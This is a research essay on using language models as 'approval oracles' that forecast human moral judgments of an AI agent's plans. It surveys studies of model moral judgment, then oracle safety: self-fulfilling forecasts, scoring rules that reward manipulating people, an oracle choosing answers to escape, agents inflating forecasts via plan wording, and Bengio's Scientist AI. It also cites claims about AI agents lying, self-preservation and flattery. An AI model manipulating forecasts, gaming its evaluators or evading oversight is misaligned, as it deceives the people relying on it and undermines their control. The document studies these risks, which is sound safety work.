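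*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests directly whether models respond to changed circumstances as people do. It finds that how well a model agrees with people on basic scenarios is only partly related to how well it matches the way added context shifts their verdicts. Some models matched people's shifts for one kind of context but diverged strongly for another. The comparison used only 20 scenarios, so the results for any particular model are uncertain.

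In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) found much worse performance on cases chosen to be ambiguous. They wrote 50 versions of each of six actions, including stealing, euthanasia and lying out of self-interest, and asked 101 people to respond with blame, support or neither. In one version, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. Of those who judged it, 59% supported the farmer and 18% blamed him.

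Three open models with 7 to 80 billion parameters matched the most common human response only about 30% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three responses would. The researchers then had the models only identify features of each story, such as whether a patient had given explicit consent, and learned from the human data how those features affected people's judgments. This raised the match rate to about 60%. Only about 17 people judged each story, so the most common response was itself uncertain in close cases, and larger models might have done better without this help. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred local judgments could greatly improve an oracle.

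### Emotion, wording and the order of the options

The agent writes the description that the oracle reads, so irrelevant wording should not change the forecast. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested this with 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They added an emotion to each situation without changing the action. For example, someone who buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one feels joy in one version and remorse in another. Seven models then rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7.

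Qwen-3-8B, a small model, changed its ratings the most. Positive emotions raised them by an average of 1.21 points, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, the changes were +0.12 and −0.24.

The researchers also used questions from ETHICS about what people can reasonably expect. These come in groups of four claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable, that differ by only a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion to all four claims made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable pair above the reasonable pair in 20% of the groups. GPT-5.1 did this in 3% of groups with a negative emotion and 4% with a positive one.

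Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not respond to emotions in this way, but they have little evidence for this. Only four people rated a sample of 100 situations, and their average ratings rose slightly, by 0.20 points with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones. It is also not obvious that people should ignore emotions entirely, since we can learn something about people from their remorse.

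Remorse was also an exception among the models, because it raised their ratings even though it is a negative emotion. An agent that describes a shut-off as something the company deeply regrets might therefore get a higher forecast than one that gives only the streets and the hours. A builder could guard against this by removing emotional language from descriptions, or by comparing forecasts made with and without it.

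The order of the options in a query can matter even more. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, and used the answers to rank seven kinds of wrong, such as disloyalty and physical harm. They repeated this with six sets of examples for each model. Swapping the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of the 30 sets. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results still changed in three of its six sets. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models psychological questionnaires. Small rephrasings had little effect on the answers, but reversing the order of the response options made them much less consistent.

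When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking much like that of most people, but none of the individual sets matched that ranking. Averages like these are common in benchmarks, but an agent acts on one answer at a time. The models in this experiment had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent. It would still be sensible for an agent choosing between two plans to ask for a separate forecast for each, or to ask in both orders and ignore a preference that changes with the order.

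Some models also confuse moral value with other kinds of value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages. Several models, including some proprietary ones, also gave higher price ratings to objects that appeared in stories about good deeds.

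Mostly, moral considerations affected the models' other ratings, rather than the other way around. For the three models whose moral ratings the researchers examined most closely, those ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98, and bad grammar hardly affected them. The confusion is therefore a small problem for an oracle that predicts moral approval. It would be a bigger problem for one that predicts whether the water company's engineers would judge a repair technically sound, because the forecast might partly reflect how kind the repair sounds.

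### Disagreement and individual judges

For plans like the summer-long cuts on the hill, an agent also needs to know how opinions are distributed. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested how well models predict this, using 1,618 real dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and 51,776 verdicts from its users. They had a model rewrite the dilemmas and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum, to make it harder for models to recall the original discussions.

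Each model gave as many verdicts as people had given, and the measure was the gap between the share of its verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable and the share of human verdicts that did. The best individual models, from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25. They did well when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap was about 0.34 when people were almost evenly split. In these cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. A panel of different models did slightly better, with an average gap of 0.22.

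The models also drew on fewer values when they explained their verdicts. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. The gap between models and people shrank considerably when the researchers prompted the models with values that people tend to bring up on the same topic.

Part of the problem may be how the model is questioned. Suppose 70% of people would approve of something. A model that leans towards approval may answer "acceptable" 99 times out of 100, because repeating the question measures the model's confidence rather than how much people disagree. The same model may well answer 72% if asked what percentage of people would approve. Dillion and colleagues compared these approaches and found that repeating the question was consistently among the worst. For GPT-5, the most accurate predictions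 came from asking for the share of people who would choose each rating, either alone or combined with an estimate of how far opinions vary. An approval oracle should therefore predict the whole distribution of ratings in a single answer.

Predicting individuals is much harder. Dillion and colleagues gave the open model Llama-3.3-70B the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area of 16,000 people who had taken part in an international survey about family life. The model predicted each person's answers to 36 questions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation. People with the same age, job and religion disagree about plenty of things, so a builder can't protect the resident with the dialysis machine by giving the oracle a few demographic facts and asking what that resident would say.

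### Judges in other countries

Models are much less accurate about how countries differ. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. They asked four models to predict the average rating of each scenario in each society. The newest model came out in early 2026, so later ones may do better.

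The models underestimated how much the societies differed. On average, the differences they predicted were 43 to 49% as large as the real ones. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more openly about how cultures differ over things they consider vulgar.

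Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the four models reproduced the difference between Algerians' and Saudis' answers to the same Arabic questionnaire, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic. The predictions were more accurate for richer and more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

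When the query did not name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they predicted for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual answers. A builder who does not specify whose judgments to forecast will therefore get something like the model's prediction of how Americans would judge.

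The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of the participants in a typical society were students. To check whether this explained the poor results, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students specifically. The average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30, so the high share of students probably does not explain the poor results.

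The family survey that Dillion and colleagues used had nationally representative samples from 32 countries, and its results appeared after the models' training ended. GPT-4.1's predictions of each country's average answers correlated at 0.60 with the real ones. This is much lower than the 0.97 for GPT-5 on American moral scenarios, although the models and questions also differed. Both models tested did well on the United States and badly on Japan and France, and Llama-3.3-70B was most accurate on India and South Africa, so the errors did not follow a simple divide between Western and other countries.

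Models also show some political skew within the United States. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models on average rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more severe than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less severe. According to Moral Foundations Theory, this is a liberal pattern. An oracle with the same leaning would probably underestimate how much a conservative town would object to running a water main through a war cemetery, for example.

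Cultural skew goes back to the first large models. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which GPT-3 was asked to summarise texts from various countries. Its summary described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English. Such skew may be easier to reduce than to eliminate, because members of many societies have written relatively little online.

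### Actions unlike anything in the training text

Suppose the water agent proposes releasing engineered bacteria into the mains to seal cracks from the inside. Residents might react as they do to fluoride, genetically modified crops or a new medicine, and these comparisons suggest very different levels of approval. The oracle has plenty of text about each of them but almost none about the plan.

Part of the study by Dillion and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Half of their 144 scenarios came from earlier research, so the models might have seen them during training. The researchers wrote the other half by changing the wording and meaning of the originals, for example by altering how much harm someone caused or whether it was intentional. Correlations with human ratings were 0.97 to 0.98 for the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones.

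This is encouraging overall, but the share of variation the models did not explain rose from about 4–6% to 10–21%. The average size of the errors did not rise significantly, so part of that increase may have come from the particular mix of new scenarios. More importantly, the new scenarios still described the sort of thing people do to one another all the time, which is very different from putting engineered bacteria in the water supply.

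Models did worse on stranger scenarios, though these were not a good test either. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models agreed less with people after small wording changes that altered a scenario's meaning. Dillion and colleagues object that some of the altered scenarios made little sense, including one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They found that models agreed better with people on scenarios that people considered clear. An agent's plans should at least be coherent, so failure in the kitten case doesn't show that an oracle would fail in the bacteria case. But the paper's recommendation to check models against human responses in every new application is a good one for an approval oracle.

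Most research does not test how well language models forecast human judgments of an AI agent's plans. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical abilities of language models, and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. Researchers usually choose these scenarios because people can understand and judge them in a few seconds. But an agent's plan may be long and technical, and may combine familiar steps in a way that nobody has considered.

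For an agent that proposes new actions, failure on unfamiliar actions is probably the most serious of the three errors. A water company can detect a wrong average by polling residents about past repairs and comparing the results with the forecasts. If the forecasts are consistently 0.10 too high, it can subtract 0.10. It can improve predictions of the spread by asking for the whole distribution. But these corrections may not work for new kinds of plans, and a capable agent is useful in large part because it can propose plans that nobody has thought of. Searching for plans with high forecasts increases the risk, because it makes the agent more likely to pick plans that the oracle overrates.

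Researchers could test for this error fairly directly by having agents produce unusual plans for real tasks, recording the oracle's forecasts, and then paying people to read and rate the plans. Sorting the plans by how closely they resemble anything in the training text would show how quickly the forecasts get worse as the resemblance decreases. The hardest part would be making sure that people understood plans like the one with the bacteria well enough to give meaningful ratings.

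Drexler proposed that an agent with an imperfect oracle stop and ask when it expects concern but is unsure of approval. The results from Dillion and colleagues partly support this. Models were fairly good at predicting how much people would disagree about a scenario, so an agent could use an oracle to identify controversial plans. But the models were poor at estimating the error in their own ratings. The agent therefore can't rely on the oracle to identify plans it is likely to misjudge. It would be safer for the builder to require a human decision whenever a plan differs too much from those that people have already rated, however confident the forecast.

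## Whether a predictor can be free of goals

Drexler's case for approval oracles assumes that a predictive model has nothing to gain from its forecasts, which critics of oracles have long doubted. A water company can correct forecasts that are too high because the training text was sparse, but it would have far more trouble if they were too high because the oracle gained from them. Those errors would appear where they did the most damage, and might disappear whenever somebody checked.

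### Answers have effects

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagine an oracle that engineers have sealed off perfectly except for the channel that carries its answers. The oracle still affects the world through the people who act on those answers, as Drexler conceded of oracles in general. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its reward is highest if it escapes, and at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. Such an oracle gives that answer to every question. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, argue more generally that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text, though it has less control over events than other agents.

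This shows that an oracle has influence, which is weaker than showing that it has goals. A pressure gauge also influences what the water company does, but it has no goals, because it reads high only when the pressure is high. Armstrong and O'Rourke's model assumes a reward for escaping, and that reward makes the oracle choose answers for their effects. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes the same distinction. People consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it, so removing the influence would defeat the purpose. The danger comes from letting the system choose which influence to have.

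An approval oracle also conveys little information in each answer. A forecast to two decimal places can take 101 values, which is less than seven bits and hardly enough to persuade anyone of anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle on this principle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. They warn that answers that are harmless individually may be dangerous in combination, so the oracle's reward must depend on only one answer. An agent that requests thousands of forecasts a day would need that precaution. Restricting the oracle to a short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers.

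### How a score can reward manipulation

Suppose the water company wants to put a meter in every home, and announces its oracle's forecast of the share of residents who approve. Some people go along with what they believe their neighbours think, so announcing a forecast q produces actual approval of

g(q) = 0.30 + 0.50q

If the company announces 0.60, then 60% approve, and no other forecast comes true.

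The company scores the oracle by picking a resident at random and charging a penalty of (1 − q)² if the resident approves and q² if not. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best average score as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. Here it does. The average penalty is

g(q) × (1 − q)² + (1 − g(q)) × q² = 0.30 − 0.10q

The honest forecast of 0.60 receives a penalty of 0.24, while announcing 1.00 receives only 0.20, even though just 80% of residents then approve. The false forecast gets the lower penalty because it moves the town closer to unanimity, which makes residents easier to predict.

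The meter example is invented, but the problem is general. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring report usually differs from what the forecaster believes. In its simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs rules that avoid this by adding audits of the expert's reports.

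For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found a solution that needs no audit. If a forecast's influence has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to one that comes true. They also prove that no rule can do this for more than two outcomes. This is a problem for an approval oracle, because the most accurate way to predict disagreement was to ask what share of people would choose each rating, and a seven-point scale has seven outcomes.

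A system that maximised its accuracy over years would have more to gain from influencing people, because it could give a bad forecast today if that made them easier to predict tomorrow. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) include an agent that maximises long-run accuracy among the things a language model might turn out to be. They want a myopic model, one that makes each prediction as good as possible without regard to later ones. A myopic model would not sacrifice today's forecast for later ones, but it could still gain from exaggerating a single forecast, as the oracle with the meters did. It would also need a score that its own influence cannot improve.

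Learning from text that people have already written meets this condition, since no prediction can change what they wrote. The trouble starts when results from an oracle's use influence which oracles are kept. Suppose the company runs five oracles in five towns and each year keeps the one with the best record. An oracle that nudged its town towards unanimity would have the best record, so the company would copy it, rewarding manipulation without having decided to.

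### Goals learned from writers and raters

A model might also pick up goals from its training text. In the September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that the people who wrote this text were pursuing goals, so the patterns a model reproduces include those goals. Self-preservation, for example, is common in human writing. Developers then train the model by trial and error to reason, carry out tasks, and behave in ways that human raters approve of. Bengio traces flattery to the training on approval, because telling people what they want to hear often scores better than telling them the truth. Trial and error may also strengthen self-preservation, since staying in operation helps with almost any other goal.

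A model has to represent fury to predict a furious letter, but it does not have to be angry. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a very capable language model could predict people with goals while having none itself. They compare the training data to the output of a camera. The model represents the world and how events in it become text on the internet, and uses this to predict what the camera will record next. It treats a prompt as an observation and infers what sort of world would have produced it.

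If that is how the oracle works, its builder has to think about who might have written the answer. A query stating that the valve has been failing since March is evidence to the model only that somebody wrote that statement. If a query describes an outlandish plan, the most likely source may be a short story, and the model will then predict how characters react. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about text written by other AI systems. If AI writes much of the comment about water companies, a faithful prediction of the next comment is a prediction of what an AI would write, including an AI with goals of its own. They recommend setting up queries so that the model predicts humans working without such systems.

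Another problem with forecasts of hindsight approval is that they concern a date later than any of the training text. When Hubinger and colleagues tested models of the GPT-3.5 generation, one often judged newspaper articles to be inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, but might accept the same article if it was dated 2100. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have no training text from the future either. An oracle asked about residents a year from now might predict how someone today would imagine them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text in chronological order, or attaching the true date and web address to each document so that a query can specify a later date.

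They are less sure that a model remains a predictor after training on human feedback. Much of the best evidence on forecasting approval comes from models that have had such training, like GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the case that these models are free of goals is weak. A model that learned to please its raters might tell the water agent that its plans are popular. The models' tendency to answer "acceptable" when people are evenly split is consistent with having learned to please raters, though the method of questioning may also explain it.

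### The Scientist AI Predictor

Scientist AI is the fullest attempt to build a predictor without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed it as a system that explains what it observes, rather than imitating people or trying to please them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) argues formally that training is unlikely to give such a system hidden aims.

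Their Predictor starts from a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over a vast range of theories about how the world works. Conditioning on a fixed dataset D gives the posterior

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

for any question y in any context x. Training pushes the Predictor, Q, towards this posterior. The prior and the data settle the ideal answer to every question, which leaves nothing for a preference to decide. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, by which they mean calibrated and non-strategic. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

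The training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause once people use them. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, it can learn that announcing 0.80 would raise approval of the meters, as long as no score depends on approval actually rising. The rule also covers the choice between finished versions, so it forbids the contest between five towns. Developers may record what happened after an answer and include it in the dataset for a later training run, but only as evidence for the Predictor to explain.

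Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Take all the ways the future could go and shuffle them, leaving the past and the prior probability of every event unchanged. Swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss is such a shuffle. Call it σ. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle of this kind, so it cannot treat one future differently from another that is equally likely. They prove that the posterior has this property. The proof is short: σ leaves the data alone and preserves the prior, so P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D) equals P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D). They don't expect a half-trained Predictor to be invariant, because it makes lopsided errors. They require instead that training treat Q and its shuffled twin alike at each step.

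One of their examples shows what this prevents. A number z moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the Predictor's announced forecast, provided that the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range comes true. Think of z as a town's support for the meters, with 0 meaning an even split. Exchanging up and down leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

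Q(up | z) − 1/2 = −[Q(up | −z) − 1/2]

To steer the town to +10, a Predictor would have to push up whenever z is below 10 and down whenever it is above. That violates the equation, so no invariant Predictor can do it.

Bengio and colleagues give two limits to the example. First, the rule allows a pull towards 0, because that pull is its own mirror image, so an invariant Predictor could keep the town evenly divided for ever. Second, how well the rule protects depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether queries can express them. They do not analyse either factor, and real towns are rarely as symmetrical as the one in the example.

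### The safety theorem, term by term

Even with a harmless target, training might stop at a Predictor that misses the target in a dangerous way. The main theorem limits the chance of this:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A designer names a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's estimate, would raise the odds of that event too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the event's log-odds by more than a limit the designer sets, compared with never answering. The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the event's probability, so doubling a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 raises them by about 0.69. The theorem calculates the rise in log-odds from the ideal posterior rather than the true probabilities, which are unknown.

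Before training, every Predictor that random initialisation could produce falls into a band according to how far its answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, and the theorem would give no information about the risk.

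The proof takes a few lines. Training ends in some band B with probability ν(B), and the share of Predictors there that are dangerous is now at most C × R. Adding up over the bands gives

Pr(dangerous) ≤ Σ ν(B) × C × R = C × R

because the probabilities ν(B) sum to 1. Bengio and colleagues call the result "algebraic" once one grants that C exists. The proof therefore adds little to anyone's confidence by itself, and the real argument is about whether C and R are small.

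The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. The chatbot can severely harm 100 people only if the Predictor wrongly passes 100 risky messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

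They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But independence is doing nearly all the work in it. One defect, such as a blind spot for slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the share would then be closer to one in 100. An appendix replaces the illustration with a limit for each band:

share dangerous after training ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

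Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how rare the harmful pattern is per question. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm, K₀ allows for a lopsided starting distribution, and K measures how well anything visible to the training process happens to pick out dangerous Predictors. Since d is astronomically large, the last term should outweigh the others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors match common ways of being wrong, as they would with a blind spot.

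The argument for a small C is that training receives no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, and it is the main benefit of consequence-invariance. The worry is that such an accident could happen if good prediction itself favours internal planning and a planner acquires aims. Bengio and colleagues reply that this planner would either be visible in its explanations or have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

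R seems very hard to measure in the bands where a useful oracle would end up, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well, which leaves practically no examples to inspect. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity is directly computable in practice. Finding dangerous Predictors could refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any could not establish it.

The argument also requires the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use, since many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable effect. The prior and the data must be neutral, and nobody can have picked the data to steer the result. Readers who reject the argument about C can use a simpler one, that with enough computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior and is then as safe as the posterior is. This simpler argument gives no protection if training stops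 early.

The theorem also doesn't cover everything a water company would want, since it leaves out honest mistakes from lack of data, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of any agent that uses the answers. A single forecast of 0.95 for the engineered bacteria, when residents would give the plan 0.20, would normally count as an honest mistake. The theorem is about an oracle that works against the town over many forecasts, which is much worse but perhaps rarer.

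### Compared with an ordinary language model

Prompting an existing chatbot cannot produce these properties. Bengio and colleagues do not start their Predictor from a pre-trained language model, and they list requirements for labeling its data but give no finished algorithm. They argue that the design keeps all of a language model's predictive power, but they have not tested this.

The first stage of ordinary training comes fairly close to their rule, since a model that learns to predict existing text gets no reward for what its predictions cause. They object that this stage teaches a model to imitate what people would say, whereas the Scientist AI separates what people claim from what is true. An approval oracle is unusual in this respect because it mostly has to predict what people would say. Training on human feedback is further from the design because it rewards answers for their effect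 on the reader, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

A builder who wants an approval oracle today might therefore do best with a language model that has had only the first stage of training. Such a model may still continue text in the voice of someone with an agenda, and it is harder to question than a chatbot. But nobody has rewarded it for pleasing its readers, and the moral structure researchers found inside language models was there before any later training.

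### When announcing approval creates it

A predictor with no goals can still determine an outcome if its forecast influences the people it is about. Suppose a town is considering a plant that turns waste water back into drinking water, and the council has promised to build it if most residents approve. Few people have a firm view, and many will wait to see what others think. If the council announces a forecast of 20% approval, the plant will look like a fringe idea and 20% will approve. If it announces 80%, the plant will look like common sense and 80% will approve, so the council will build it.

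Both forecasts are accurate, because a poll the next day would confirm whichever one the council announced, but only one leads to a plant. The penalty from the example with the meters is also the same for both, averaging 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Something else, such as a quirk of training or a hidden preference, must determine which forecast the system gives, and therefore the town's water supply. If the two possible answers were 20% and 95%, the average penalties would be 0.16 and 0.0475, and a system that maximised its score would choose 95%, which leads to the plant.

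Some questions have no accurate answer. Suppose that if the predictor announces 50% approval or more, the plant's opponents campaign and only 40% of people approve, but if it announces anything lower, the opponents become complacent and 60% approve. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 10 points.

A wrong forecast can also go uncorrected without persuading anyone. If the oracle predicts 0.30 approval for the plant and an agent drops the plan, nobody asks the residents, and the company never learns that 70% would have said yes. Polling people about a random sample of rejected plans would reveal such errors fairly cheaply.

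### Taking the choice away from the oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Usually, the system shuts down with a reward of zero before people see the forecast. On rare occasions, which the designers call erasures, a machine hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast against it. The reward is

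R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because whenever there are readers there is no reward. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody sees the forecast.

In a test of this, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased unread, but not when people read them, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the forecasts. For that company, a forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5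 = 10.5.

The method needs an automatic way to check answers, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate that check. An automated poll would be enough for present approval. Hindsight approval is harder to check because the company would have to carry out some plans without seeing a forecast first. The company must also not ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer has been erased, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

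The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI contains a similar idea. To avoid forecasts that swing elections, Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict a simulated world in which it does not exist or has no effect. Heitzig objects that such answers describe the wrong world, because anyone reading the forecast knows that it has been read. The objection holds for the waste-water plant, where the council publishes the number. It is much less of a problem for a private approval oracle, whose forecast only the agent sees. Residents cannot react to a number they never hear, so the simulated world is close to the real one.

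The 2026 paper keeps the effects of the forecast in view. Bengio and colleagues treat an announced forecast as an intervention, which means that the Predictor answers questions like "if the council announced q, how many would approve?" A forecast is consistent if

q = Q(approve | the council announces q)

Separate software, not the Predictor, picks among the consistent values, using written rules that people can audit. One allowed rule is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. If no value is consistent, the software can take the one with the smallest gap.

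This makes the choice visible, but whoever writes the rule still decides whether the town approves of the plant. Even a rule that looks neutral, such as preferring less harm, will favour the 20% if harm means contamination and the 80% if it means drought. The Predictor also has to predict how people would react to announcements that nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial opportunities for forecasts to influence events, so that the dataset contains some examples of this.

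Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values. The set must contain exactly the results that could follow if people acted on the answer or any part of it. Several sets may qualify, so the oracle reports the smallest, which a theorem about ordered sets guarantees to exist. The simplest version allows only intervals. It assumes that higher forecasts never lower approval, and that announcing a range never produces a reaction outside the reactions to the single values in it. The answer then runs from the result if the oracle stays silent to the value people would reach by asking repeatedly, each time taking the last answer into account.

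Suppose that 40% of residents would approve of the plant if nobody announced anything, and that the consistent forecasts are 20%, 50% and 80%. The 50% is a tipping point, from which any small change sends opinion towards one of the other two. Starting from 40%, opinion slides to 20%, so the interval is 20 to 40%. The remedies give different answers for the same town:

| Remedy | Forecast for the plant |
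|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% |
| Intervention with an open rule | Whichever consistent value the rule selects |
| Smallest interval | 20 to 40% |
| Smallest interval that includes every consistent forecast | 20 to 80% |

The smallest interval leaves out 80%, although that is a perfectly accurate forecast. It also depends heavily on the starting point, which is the approval that silence would give. If that were 55%, the interval would be 55 to 80%, so an error of a few points near the tipping point reverses the advice. Heitzig offers the wider interval for people who want to treat all consistent forecasts alike, and calls the choice between the two a real modelling decision. A person makes that decision once, in advance, which is safer than letting the oracle make it each time. The drawback is that the answer may be too wide to use, and without the restriction to intervals it can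 be a set of scattered points. Computing a set also requires estimating how people would react to reports that nobody has made, which Heitzig lists as an open problem.

An agent could use an interval by going ahead with a plan if the interval is entirely above the cut-off, dropping the plan if it is entirely below, and asking a person otherwise. But for most of the water agent's plans, it would be simpler to keep the forecasts private and use the counterfactual answer.

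Privacy has its limits, because residents will eventually learn that an oracle exists and how the agent uses it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses "solipsistic" to describe systems that treat other people's adaptation as just a harder prediction problem. It argues that predicting people who know about the prediction is "an active intervention", since they may adapt to it, and that no past data can show how they will behave once such a system is in wide use. If the hill's residents discover that a low forecast for any district blocks a plan, they have a reason to write angrier letters, and the next oracle will learn from those letters even if it has no goals.

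## What happens when an agent uses the forecasts to choose actions

Like the hill's residents, the water agent has a reason to influence the forecasts. It needs a high forecast to get a plan through, and it both chooses the plans and writes their descriptions. Using an oracle without goals doesn't prevent this, because the pressure comes from the agent. Its strength depends mainly on what the agent does with the forecast it receives.

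### Veto, ranking and target

An agent can use the forecast as a veto. It then plans the overnight shut-off for engineering reasons and goes ahead if the forecast is above 0.80. It gains nothing by raising the forecast from 0.85 to 0.95, so it stops looking for other plans once one passes.

An agent that uses the forecasts to rank plans draws up a few that would all fix the valve and carries out the one with the highest forecast. Small differences in the forecasts can now change what the agent does, but only by changing which of these plans it picks.

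An agent that uses the forecast as a target aims only to raise it, so it values fixing the valve only if that raises the forecast. It will search through schedules, wordings and plans that have nothing to do with valves, and may conclude that residents would most like a month of free water. Christiano's Arthur is this kind of agent, although he chooses single actions rather than long plans.

Imagine that the oracle overrates any plan that mentions a refund by 0.15. If the agent vetoes plans with forecasts below 0.80, the error lets through only plans that mention a refund and whose correct forecast is between 0.65 and 0.80. If the agent ranks five plans, it picks the wrong one when the best plan doesn't mention a refund and a slightly worse one does. If the agent revises its plans to raise the forecast, every plan will soon mention a refund. A test of the oracle's accuracy on ordinary plans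 would give the same result in all three cases, because the oracle is the same.

### What a veto catches, and for how long

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and that the veto passes 5% of the harmful ones and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The averages are then

harmful actions that get through: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

harmless actions that the veto stops: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

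The chance that an action the agent carries out is harmful falls from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 20,000, which is a large improvement for a fairly ordinary classifier. But fewer than 5% of the blocked actions are harmful (9.5 out of about 209), so anyone who reviews them will see almost nothing but false alarms.

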